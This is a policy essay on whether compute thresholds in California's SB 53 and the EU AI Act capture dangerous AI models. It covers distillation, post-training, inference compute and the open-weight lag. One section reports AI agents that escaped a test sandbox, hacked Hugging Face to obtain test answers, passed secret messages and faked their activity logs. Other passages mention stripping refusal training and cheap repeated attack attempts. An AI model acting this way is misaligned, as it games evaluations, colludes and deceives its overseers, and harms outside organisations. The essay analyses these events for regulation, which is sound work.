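In December 2024 DeepSeek published a figure of under $6 million for V3, and in early 2025 many people concluded from it that a frontier model could be built cheaply. Epoch AI put the training of R1, which DeepSeek built on V3, at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. That comes to $5.6 million at $2 a chip-hour, so DeepSeek's figure is believable as the cost of a final run. It left out experiments, failed attempts, salaries and the reasoning model from which V3 had learned. If DeepSeek's final runs took the same share of its research computing as at the companies Denain and Wu studied, that computing cost between $25 million and $60 million in total.

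R1 nonetheless took relatively little compute to train. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for OpenAI's o1, which R1 nearly matched, was 4 × 10^25 FLOP, ten times as much. R1's final run was below even the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so a regulator relying on the compute used in that run would have missed it.

### Further training and borrowed models

Reinforcement learning and other training done after pretraining can improve a model's abilities a lot for their cost. After the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score on Epoch AI's index of overall ability rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year among models without reasoning training. On some mathematics and science tests, early reasoning models needed roughly a tenth of the computation that older models would have needed for the same score.

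OpenAI used less computation to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, because it gave a smaller model more training after the initial stage, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. A compute threshold between those two amounts would have covered GPT-4.5 but missed its more capable successor. California's SB 53 counts the later training, but that doesn't help much when the later training adds little to the total but greatly increases a model's abilities. This problem may be temporary, because if developers keep expanding reinforcement learning, it will eventually push the total over a threshold.

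The base model and its later training don't have to come from the same developer. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has the same base as its earlier K3 and differs mainly in having had much more reinforcement learning (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Moonshot paid for both stages, so a law could count its spending on them together. But both models are open-weight, so anyone can download their parameters, and another company could now continue training K3.1 Pro without having paid for either stage.

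*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes related ways to stay below a threshold, such as reusing parts of existing models or enlarging a trained network and then training it further. A law can count the original computation toward the new model's total, as SB 53 seems to, but a regulator has to know where the model came from. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) surveys the EU, the United States and Britain and finds that all three have relied on developers' own figures. None can independently tell whether a developer has used distillation or fine-tuning to get around a threshold.

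Adapting a model can make it more dangerous without making it more capable. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but anyone who has the parameters can often remove this refusal behavior with further training. CNAS reported in 2024 that someone had made an "uncensored" version of Meta's Llama 2 with 19 hours of training.

### Inference compute

A finished model can also do more if its user pays for extra computation so it can work on a problem longer or try again. Training thresholds don't count this computation because it happens after training.

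For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how far AI models could get in a simulated attack on a company network using up to 100 million tokens. The attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. A full-length run cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, although V4-Pro didn't get as far.

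At $1.19 per attempt, an attacker can afford many attempts. If a cheap model succeeds 5% of the time and each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one success in 60 attempts is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%, at a total cost of $71. A criminal with a single target can afford that, though a company answering millions of ordinary questions can't afford 60 attempts at each one. The cost is also falling. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of running a model at a given test score has dropped five- to tenfold a year.

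Repeated attempts help only if the attacker can recognise a success. A hacker can see whether a break-in worked, but somebody with 60 virus designs would need a laboratory to find the one that works. Repetition also doesn't help with a step the model can never do. In AISI's test, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled, though AISI couldn't tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked hacking skill or the ability to keep a long plan going.

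Nobody knows how much training can be replaced by using more computation when a model runs. Ansari writes that an ability that requires 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers once may require only 10^24 if the model samples repeatedly or reasons at length, but he gives no measurement to support those numbers. A research-spending trigger could count the computation a developer uses to run its own AI researchers, but it would not count what customers or attackers spend.

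### Will the meek inherit the earth?

The most general version of the objection is that large spending buys only a temporary lead. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, compare two imaginary developers. One, the "meek" developer, spends $1,000 on every model it trains. The other starts at $1,000 and spends about 3.6 times as much each year. Both get the same yearly improvements, 2.8-fold from algorithms and 1.4-fold from hardware, and both follow the same scaling law:

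loss = 1.7 + 1070 × C^(−0.155)

Here C is the training compute after adjusting for better algorithms, and 1.7 is the error that no amount of training can remove. Each tenfold increase in C leaves 70% of the remaining error. With a starting value of 10^20 FLOP, the formula gives these gaps:

| Years from the start | Rich developer's budget | Meek developer's budget | Gap in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
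| 1 | $3,600 | $1,000 | 0.12 |
| 3.3 | $70,000 | $1,000 | 0.20 |
| 10 | $340 million | $1,000 | 0.09 |
| 15 | $195 billion | $1,000 | 0.03 |

The gap grows for a little over three years and then shrinks, even though the rich developer's budget keeps growing exponentially. By then the rich developer has removed most of the error that can be removed, and the meek developer is catching up through the improvements both share. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that no company can expect to keep a large advantage just by having more money, at least under the current way of training. They argue that while the advantage is large, governments have a "governance window" in which rules can concentrate on a few big developers.

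The mathematics is sound, but the conclusion depends on loss being the right measure. Two models can predict ordinary text almost equally well while only one can do arithmetic, because so little ordinary text depends on arithmetic. The lead also lasts longer on tasks that need several correct answers in a row. Superintelligence would probably involve both reinforcement learning, which can teach skills that go beyond human text, and contests in which a slightly better player nearly always wins. Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether their model applies to either.

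Gundlach and coauthors call their own evidence inconclusive. Models with a fixed, low running cost had been catching up with the best models, but when parameter counts were used as a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap seemed steady or growing. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a later paper with Gundlach as first author, undermines the earlier paper's assumption that both developers get the same yearly improvement from new methods. If new methods save more computation at larger scale, the developer with the smaller budget improves less each year and catches up more slowly.

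### How far behind the cheaper models are

The usual way to measure how far an open-weight model lags behind closed models is to find the first closed model with the same score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its parameters in November 2026. By 3 December, the lag had grown to 93 days because no stronger open model was available. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

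Other general measures show a similar lag between open and closed models. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) reports an average lag of four months since January 2026, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at 4.4 months for the length of task a model can complete.

In July 2026, AISI found that open-weight models lagged closed ones in hacking by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) reported a slightly longer lag in October. The newest result is from December, in AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). On three new simulated networks, Kimi, a Chinese model, matched a closed model that dates from June, about five months before Kimi's parameters became public. Moonshot, Kimi's developer,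 had deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working exploits before releasing it.

These figures probably understate the real lag. Companies may have strong models for months before releasing them, as Raschka points out, and developers can train for well-known public tests. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, reports that the gap is almost twice as large on private tests. The lag also changes over time. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes a cycle in which a leading company makes a breakthrough, then the others work out how it was done and catch up.

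An open-weight model can be expensive to build. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and its developer may well be above some thresholds itself. The lag measures how soon other people can get an ability without paying for the training. It is a little longer for models that run on ordinary equipment. In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that models small enough for a home graphics card matched the frontier within a year.

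In 2024 CNAS expected developers without access to the newest chips to be two to three years behind. Chinese companies, the main target of American chip controls, have done much better than that. Distillation is probably part of the reason. So are smuggled and rented chips, since CNAS had assumed the controls would work as well as possible.

### The biggest spenders also benefit

Defenders of spending thresholds reply that better methods help rich developers too. If every developer becomes three times as efficient, one with ten times its rival's computation keeps that tenfold advantage. Rich developers are also using more computation. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), training compute for the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year. Combined with a threefold annual gain in efficiency, that is equivalent to a fifteenfold yearly increase in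 computation.

Recent hacking results support this reply. In April 2026, AISI measured some of its largest jumps in hacking ability to date, from two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that British and American government testers in July gave the open-weight Kimi K3 an overall hacking score of 32.2%, while the top American models averaged 76.2%. Ho adds that Google and OpenAI, both with ample computing power, developed the Transformer-based language model, scaling laws and reasoning models.

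But the reply supports a threshold on a company's research budget better than one on single training runs, since most of Anthropic's 2026 models reportedly used less than 10^26 FLOP. The reply could also fail if a small laboratory found a breakthrough that worked well at small scale and kept it secret. Ho thinks this is unlikely but doesn't rule it out.

More importantly, a model behind the frontier can still be dangerous. If a model is skilled enough to help someone make a biological weapon, it is just as dangerous after the leading companies have built more capable ones, and by then more people have access to that skill. The reply therefore works for superintelligence, where the first arrival matters most, but not for dangers that older models can already pose.

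### Lowering the threshold

Governments can respond to those older dangers by lowering the threshold as training becomes more efficient. If the compute needed falls threefold each year, a threshold that starts at 10^26 FLOP has to reach 10^25 after 2.1 years and 10^24 after 4.2. A year's delay leaves it three times too high, or ten times if Ho's newer guess is right. The EU AI Act allows its threshold to change but has no formula for changing it, and some experts want to raise it to 10^26 because more and more models exceed the current one. That would reduce paperwork for harmless models, which is their concern, but a larger number of dangerous models would fall below the threshold.

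*The Closing Window* (2026) explains that lowering the threshold stops working once a developer can train a dangerous model on a small group of unmonitored chips, because the government can't find the people who exceed the limit. The extreme case is a single home graphics card. If such a card does 10^14 useful operations a second, it does about 3 × 10^21 in a year, roughly 30,000 times less than 10^26. If an ability takes 10^26 FLOP to train now, a year on that card would be enough after 9.4 years if the compute required falls threefold each year, or after 4.5 years if it falls tenfold. Those dates are probably too early, because some methods save less compute at small scale and a home card has little memory, but a low threshold would become unenforceable well before a single card was enough.

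### Using the lag

Even if dangerous abilities will spread, the months between their first appearance and their wide availability are useful. AISI calls this preparation time. Defenders with access to the strongest closed models can use them to find and repair weaknesses before attackers get an equally good model without safeguards. Officials can use spending thresholds to identify which companies to test first.

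For some attacks, a few months is not enough time for defenders to prepare. When a browser maker publishes the code for a security fix, attackers can study it before users receive the update. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) used the open-weight model GLM-5.3 to turn such fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Defenders then have only until the update goes out, however far GLM-5.3 is behind the frontier. Organisations also differ in how fast they can react. A critic of open release told The Next Web in *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital can't.

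The lag also disappears if someone steals a frontier model's parameters. And it doesn't protect against a danger that needs to happen only once. If the first superintelligence escapes its developer's control, it makes little difference that the second is four months away.

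## Two hard cases from 2026: Anthropic's training figures and the Hugging Face intrusion

Two events raised doubts about California's SB 53 during its first year in force. In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's systems, and a state official said the law did not require a report. In December, Anthropic disclosed that most of its recent models were trained with less computation than the law's threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The disclosure is evidence against that threshold, but the break-in was exempt from reporting mainly because of how SB 53 defines a reportable incident.

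### What Anthropic disclosed

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder in charge of scaling up its models safely, published the disclosure on 4 December. 凤凰网 reported that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had used less than 10^26 FLOP, and some considerably less. These included models that had advanced the frontier. According to backslashN, McCandlish later confirmed that the count also covered post-training.

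He gave no total for any model and did not name the ones above the threshold. Vladimir Nesov, a LessWrong writer, guesses in a reply to backslashN that Opus 4.5 to 4.8 were below it and that Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's most capable models, were above it. Nesov had earlier estimated that pre-training an Opus 4 model took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, but he now uses a quarter of that, 7.5 × 10^25. Evidently, an outsider who studies these models closely can still misjudge whether one is above the legal threshold.

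Some of Nesov's error may come from assuming that Anthropic trained with 8-bit numbers. He now suspects it used 16-bit numbers, which are more precise but slower to process. Older AI chips work about twice as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit, and Nvidia's newest chips work 4.4 times as fast. On the older chips, a run of 10^26 FLOP that costs $140 million in 16-bit would cost about $70 million in 8-bit. SB 53 counts all "integer or floating-point operations" alike, according to the text on the California Department of Technology's website. Two developers could therefore rent the same chips for the same month, and only the one using 8-bit numbers might cross the threshold.

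Distillation, in which a model learns from a teacher model, is another possible gap. Nesov thinks Opus 4.8 may have learned partly from Mythos 5. If it did, and Anthropic counted only the computation for Opus 4.8 itself, the figure leaves out the large amount of computation used to train Mythos 5. SB 53's definition doesn't mention teacher models.

In early 2025 Anthropic told the academic Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, but that future models would be much bigger, according to a note Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog. At $2 a chip-hour, $30 million buys about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so a successor could use four times as much compute and still stay below the threshold.

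### What McCandlish concluded from it

McCandlish argued that computation is a less accurate guide to the pace of progress than people outside the companies assume. Many recent gains came from better algorithms, and as AI does more of the research on algorithms, progress could speed up further even if training runs hardly grow. He still regards computing as an important foundation for AI development, but he wants regulators to consider what models can do and how much AI is speeding up research, as well as the size of single runs.

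He also defended the 10^25 FLOP threshold that Anthropic has recommended since June. He expects it to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently and so has more models between the two thresholds. He acknowledged that Anthropic can't see its rivals' figures.

McCandlish said that publishing the information hurt Anthropic's competitive position, which is probably true because rivals now know that they can reach the same level with less compute. But publishing it also supports a policy Anthropic already favoured and signals to investors that the company uses its chips well. The claim fits Epoch AI's list from May 2026, which had no Claude model above 10^26, though that list also relied on estimates.

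On LessWrong, backslashN worried about what the disclosure means for international agreements. Under a proposal called Plan A, developers would publish their algorithmic advances, and inspectors would monitor every group of chips large enough to exploit them dangerously. If frontier models need less computation than the plan assumes, inspectors would have to find smaller groups of chips, and more of them. Another commenter concluded that secret projects would be easier, so a pause could not last as long.

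Nesov replied that this depends on how much computation the dangerous abilities take. Suppose Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and training methods have since become three times as efficient. Matching Fable 5.0 would still take 10^26 FLOP, and matching its successor would take more. Both inputs are guesses, but the example shows how most Claude models could be below 10^26 FLOP while the most dangerous ones remain above it.

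The consequences for SB 53 are also limited, because the law probably still covers Anthropic even though some of its models fell below the threshold. If even one Claude model used more than 10^26 FLOP, Anthropic is a large frontier developer and must publish a risk framework. Its smaller models are exempt only from the duties that apply to each frontier model, such as publishing a description at release.

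### The Hugging Face intrusion

During an internal test of hacking ability, agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and on a more capable unreleased model escaped from a closed test environment. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a public platform for open-weight models and datasets, to get the test's answers. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) says that Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July and that OpenAI disclosed its own role five days later. Mission Local reported that about 700 agents took part.

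At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports, said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. A spokesperson for his office later explained that SB 53 isn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. This suggests that Snow was referring to the kind of incident rather than to the size of the model, although "threshold" could be read as the law's 10^26 threshold.

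SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require actual harm, and nobody was injured in the Hugging Face intrusion. The fourth applies when a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must also happen outside a test designed to provoke it and show that catastrophic risk has materially increased. Arnold and Llerena doubted in July that the intrusion met all of these conditions.

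At the time, it was unclear whether the agents had been deceptive, because they might simply have used every available means to pass the test. In late August, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. These findings make deception much easier to show, but they came out after Snow had given his view.

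Journalists and lawyers read the exception for tests differently. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena point out that OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking in a closed environment, not to provoke an attack on a real company. Their reading fits the wording better, because the law excludes only tests designed to produce the deceptive behaviour.

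Catastrophic risk was the hardest condition to meet, because SB 53 reserves the term for events on the scale of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Hundreds of agents cooperating against their developer's wishes might well make such an event more likely. But OpenAI could reasonably answer that a break-in with no injuries and limited financial damage falls far short of that scale.

Legislators deliberately narrowed the definition. The California Assembly's privacy committee reports that, before SB 53 passed, some incident categories were limited to incidents that actually cause harm. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi 2026), says SB 53 is supposed to produce evidence about AI risks for future policy. A law with that purpose should cover an escape that hurts nobody, because officials can learn from it before a worse one happens.

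McCandlish instead blamed reliance on the 10^26 threshold alone for leaving the Hugging Face incident outside regulation, according to 凤凰网. The threshold may be a second reason. The deception category covers only frontier models, and a California Assembly (2025) analysis records that another late amendment excluded models below the compute threshold. If both OpenAI models were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, SB 53 would not have required a report about them even if someone had died. But OpenAI, like most developers, keeps its training figures secret, and McCandlish has no access to them. Whatever the models' size, the law's definition of an incident was enough to exclude this one.

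A trigger based on a model's capabilities, rather than its training compute, might have applied sooner. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) in July that the hack appeared to put OpenAI's models at the "critical" level of the company's safety policy, where it had promised to pause development. That level depends on what a model can do, but OpenAI decides when a model has reached it. Fortune reported that less than a month after disclosing the hack, the company announced that a different model, Astra, had crossed a critical threshold for cyberattacks, and that it paused some internal work on Astra.

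### Calls for a stronger law

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, told KQED in July that he still considered SB 53 strong. In September he told Mission Local that the vetoed SB 1047 would have covered the intrusion because the state had several ways to trigger it. He may be right, but SB 1047 also had a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, and nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the two models crossed it. His case is stronger on prevention, because one of SB 1047's yearly audits might have found the weaknesses in OpenAI's test environment before the intrusion. Newsom's office replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs".

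On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed. It wanted the law to make developers monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout a model's development, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. By serious incidents, OpenAI meant those in which a model could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information.

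That wording closely fits the Hugging Face intrusion but covers little else. One day before OpenAI admitted its part in the hack, it disclosed that another unreleased model had escaped its test environment and posted to the software site GitHub. This escape might not count under OpenAI's proposal because no outsider's confidential information seems to have been at risk, even though the company had lost control of a model in much the same way. The request also left the 10^26 threshold unchanged.

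The Department of Technology might recommend changing that threshold in its review of SB 53's definitions, due on 1 January 2027. The review's entry in the state's register of agency reports shows no filing yet (State of California, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*). A broader state report came out first, on 18 November. The Government Operations Agency prepared it with help from four outside experts (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

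The announcement of this report refers to dozens of recent escapes from test environments and warns of more frequent incidents, and even a loss of human control, if the state doesn't act. It makes these main recommendations:

- the state sets baseline safety standards for all AI companies
- independent testers check models during training, development and deployment
- companies report more kinds of safety incident
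- companies prepare a way to shut down their models, and the state can order a shutdown in an emergency
- the state can cap recursive self-improvement

Two of these ideas, outside checks and a shutdown plan, resemble parts of the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024. He objected that rules for only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". Standards for all AI companies would answer that objection, but they would be costly if every start-up had to pay for the same tests as OpenAI. The cap on self-improvement would need a measure that SB 53 lacks. Anthropic's September proposal includes a possible one, the share of AI research that AI performs. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* reports that legislators introduced bills on self-improving AI and independent oversight in December.

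### Would a different threshold have helped?

The table applies four possible changes to SB 53. The $1 billion test is Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample threshold for a company's yearly research spending. The table treats the duties as covering all the models of a company that meets this threshold.

| Change to SB 53 | Claude models below 10^26 FLOP | Hugging Face intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 10^25 FLOP | Most probably covered | Probably still not reportable |
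| $1 billion research-spending test | All covered | Probably still not reportable |
| OpenAI's definition of an incident, with the 10^26 threshold | Still not covered | Reportable if the models used more than 10^26 FLOP |
| OpenAI's definition and the $1 billion test | All covered | Reportable |

Anthropic's disclosure is good evidence against a threshold of 10^26 FLOP per model, but poor evidence against one of 10^25. A model would fall below the lower threshold only if it used less than a tenth of the amount McCandlish named. Even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, was probably above it. But the margin won't last, because the computation needed to match a given model falls each year. If an Opus 4 model took 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP, a developer could match it with 10^25 after 22 months if the computation needed falls threefold a year, or after less than 11 months if it falls tenfold.

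A test of company-wide research spending would cover both cases, because Anthropic and OpenAI each spend far more than $1 billion a year on research.

A newcomer could still fall below the spending test's threshold. At $2 a chip-hour, a run of 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP costs about $105 million. A developer that trained one such model would spend between $460 million and $1.1 billion on research computing if its final run took the same share of that computing as at the companies Denain and Wu studied. It would spend less if it could copy methods that Anthropic had paid to discover. A separate threshold of 10^25 FLOP would cover this developer. Anthropic's own framework might not, because it also sets a condition on revenue or research spending.

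OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, all very large spenders, are the only companies known to have had such escapes in 2026. This only weakly supports a spending test, because smaller developers may have had escapes and not disclosed them. As KQED pointed out, no law required public disclosure.

OpenAI was easy to identify as a frontier developer, but the state had difficulty getting information. According to Arnold and Llerena, existing state laws require little more than a date and a short summary even for a reportable incident. The two propose requiring reports on unexpected abilities and security failures before anyone is hurt, and giving officials the power to investigate. Without that power, outsiders depend on what a company agrees to show them. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research examine only 18 days of activity, although it had noticed irregularities in May. They also agreed not to investigate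 how well its safeguards had worked or how it had responded. California's attorney general later subpoenaed the company, according to CBS News (*California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*).

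## The objection that risk lies in use, not in size

A government can lower its spending threshold if a cheap model turns out to be dangerous, but some critics think no threshold would help, however low, because the danger depends on where and how people use a system. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, give the example of phishing, in which criminals send emails that trick people into giving away passwords. A phishing email can look like any ordinary email, and the harm is on the web page it links to, which is not part of the model's input. To be sure that a model never helped with phishing, its developer would have to stop it from writing emails at all.

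Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, conclude that, with a few exceptions, nobody can judge safety by looking at the model alone. The researcher Sara Hooker makes a narrower claim, that computation is a bad measure of a model's risk. She leaves room for better measures of the model, which Narayanan and Kapoor mostly rule out.

### Hooker's case against compute thresholds

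*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) responds to the thresholds in President Biden's executive order and the EU AI Act. When she wrote it, Hooker led the research lab of Cohere, a company known for relatively small models, and some of her examples come from Cohere.

Her premise is that the link between computation and risk is uncertain and changing. Better data, training methods and network designs let developers get more from each operation. On one public leaderboard, the average of the best daily scores for models with at most 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily beat BLOOM, with 176 billion. Search tools and extra thinking time also improve a model without adding to the computation counted as training.

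The leaderboard comparisons are weaker evidence than they seem, because they compare models by parameter count, not computation. By the rule of thumb for pre-training, an 8-billion-parameter model takes as much computation as a 180-billion-parameter model if it trains on about 22 times as much text. Developers were training small models on much more text in those years, so some of the improvement came from extra computation, which a compute threshold counts.

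Hooker next argues that nobody can predict which abilities will appear at a given scale, because scaling laws predict only a model's loss. She adds that researchers often fit these laws to fewer than 100 models, and that small errors grow when they extrapolate across several orders of magnitude. Some abilities are easier to predict, and coding ability has improved fairly steadily across ten orders of magnitude. But without a forecast for the dangerous abilities, she argues, a government has no scientific reason to choose 10^26 FLOP over a higher or lower number. Neither the executive order nor the EU gave a scientific reason for its threshold.

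She also objects that a count of operations describes one model, while most products are systems. A company may chain together several models, each below the threshold, or give a model tools that make it far more useful. Two models with the same count can also pose different risks if only one has been trained to refuse harmful requests.

Hooker concludes that fixed thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She would replace them with a threshold that moves as models change. Each year, regulators would examine the top 5 to 10% of models on an index that combines several measures of risk. They could rank specialised models separately, against others of the same kind. The EU defines its poverty line in a similar way, as 60% of the median income, so the line rises with incomes.

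A moving threshold would solve the problem of drift but create others. The top 5% of 200 models is 10 models, but if developers then published 1,000 minor variants, the top 5% would grow to 60. The rule would also flag the same share of models each year, whether all of them were harmless or half were dangerous. And a developer couldn't know before training whether its model would land in the top group, because part of the index would come from tests of finished models.

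### How her argument has held up

Anthropic figures reported by 凤凰网 show that her warning about progress without larger training runs has held up well. More computation has also sometimes produced disappointing results. Transformer reports that many people found GPT-4.5 underwhelming despite its very large training run.

Predicting what AI systems will do hasn't become much easier either. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that people often discover a system's unexpected abilities only after its release. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a risk assessment of a coding model, finds that unsafe tendencies also emerge unpredictably with scale.

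Hooker treats this uncertainty as a reason not to rely on thresholds, but it also supports them. If developers can't tell what a model ten times larger will do, someone should examine it before anyone relies on it. A safety inspector can insist on examining a new aircraft without knowing which part will fail. Her argument is much stronger against using a threshold to decide which models to ban, because a government that bans a model assumes it knows what the model would have done.

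Her complaint that thresholds applied to almost no existing models is now out of date for the EU. Epoch AI's May 2026 list had about eighteen models above 10^25 FLOP, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects 165 by the end of 2028. The paper also projects 81 models above 10^26 FLOP, which would require very fast growth from the three on Epoch AI's list.

The evidence also goes against her suggestion that computation is losing its connection to ability. *Is There "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that training compute explains 80 to 90% of the differences in performance at the frontier. METR's time horizon measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, based on how long they would take a person. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) reports that both this horizon and computation have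 grown exponentially since 2019. This second finding is weaker evidence, because two quantities that both rise every year will look related even if neither causes the other.

Hooker and these later researchers can both be right, because they look at different ranges of computation. In the *Secret Sauce* data, computation at the frontier grew about 5,000-fold, enough to outweigh nearly everything else. A regulator with a threshold of 10^26 mostly has to sort models within a factor of ten of it. In that range, a company's skill matters a great deal, and the same research finds large differences in how efficiently companies use computation. A compute threshold can therefore separate frontier developers from hobbyists but can't rank the frontier developers, and none of these studies measures risk.

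Whitfill and colleagues also assume that investment in computing helps developers find better algorithms, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. If so, Hooker's evidence that algorithms drive progress weakens the case for measuring single training runs much more than the case for measuring a company's whole research budget.

### Newsom's veto

Three months after Hooker's essay, Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have covered models above set thresholds for both cost and computation. His *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) says the key question is whether to regulate by those measures or to evaluate a system's actual risks regardless of them.

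He rejected the bill partly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models. He said this could make people feel safer than they were, since smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. It would have applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them, and he thought this could hold back useful innovation. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their abilities were developing.

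Newsom agreed with the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and said a California-only law might well be justified. He mentioned that in the previous 30 days he had signed more than a dozen bills on specific, known risks. On the day of the veto he also announced that outside experts would help the state, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

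In a statement from his office, Senator Wiener complained that the message faulted the bill both for doing too little and for going too far. The two criticisms are consistent if risk depends on use, because a size threshold then misses risky uses of small models and burdens harmless uses of large ones. Wiener's other reply was harder to answer. He said that companies building very powerful technology now faced no binding restrictions from American lawmakers, and that nobody can enforce a voluntary promise. The bills Newsom had signed dealt with matters such as deepfakes, and none required developers to secure a model against theft before training it.

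Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, objected that the bill mostly required developers to have a safety policy, publish it and follow it. That understates the bill, which also banned releases that posed an unreasonable risk. A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which imposed lighter duties but set a threshold of 10^26 FLOP and still applied regardless of where or how anyone used the model.

### Resilience

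Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to concentrate on resilience, society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They contrast it with what they call nonproliferation, which tries to limit who can get powerful AI, for example through licences for developers or bans on open-weight models. They set out their view at greatest length in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. In it, they describe AI as a major invention like electricity and expect it to change society over decades as people learn to use it.

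These critics argue that nonproliferation would be very hard to enforce, since the knowledge needed to build models is widespread and training keeps getting cheaper. If a government did enforce it, a few companies would supply everyone, and one flaw in a popular model could affect every product built on it. And if someone leaked a restricted model, a society that had relied on the restriction would have few other defences.

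These critics would put defences where attacks do damage. Email filters and secure browsers stop phishing regardless of who wrote the message. Companies that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences whether the customer got the idea from a chatbot or a textbook. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, from May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan add that open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so restrictions gain little time. They argue that governments should use that time to strengthen hospitals, schools and power grids.

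Kapoor and Narayanan's best evidence comes from software security. Automated tools that anyone could download have long found flaws on a scale no unaided person could match. Defenders benefited more than attackers because they had the same tools and better access to their own systems. But finding a flaw helps defenders only if they can fix it in time, and the Firefox attacks built with GLM-5.3 worked because users had not yet received the fix. Kapoor and Narayanan don't expect a smooth transition either, and they recall that 15-year-olds once brought down leading shopping sites.

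Resilience also requires many public bodies to work well together, and the two admit that the American government is bad at this. They suspect that officials find it easier to put the burden on a few AI companies than to improve thousands of hospitals and water systems.

Narayanan and Kapoor reserve their strongest objections for what they call extraordinary interventions, which restrict people because of harms that haven't happened, put the burden on toolmakers rather than on the people who misuse the tools, or bypass normal lawmaking. An executive order banning training would do all three. A reporting duty passed by a legislature restricts very little, and they support several duties of this kind, including transparency for developers, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. Their argument is therefore strong against limits and rules requiring permission, but it hardly applies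 to scrutiny.

Narayanan and Kapoor reject expected-cost calculations as an argument for scrutiny. An insurer can price car accidents because it has records of millions of them, but no such record exists for superintelligence, and experts' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. A government that accepts this can still justify scrutiny as a way to gather evidence, which they say should be a central goal of AI policy.

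### Rules for each application

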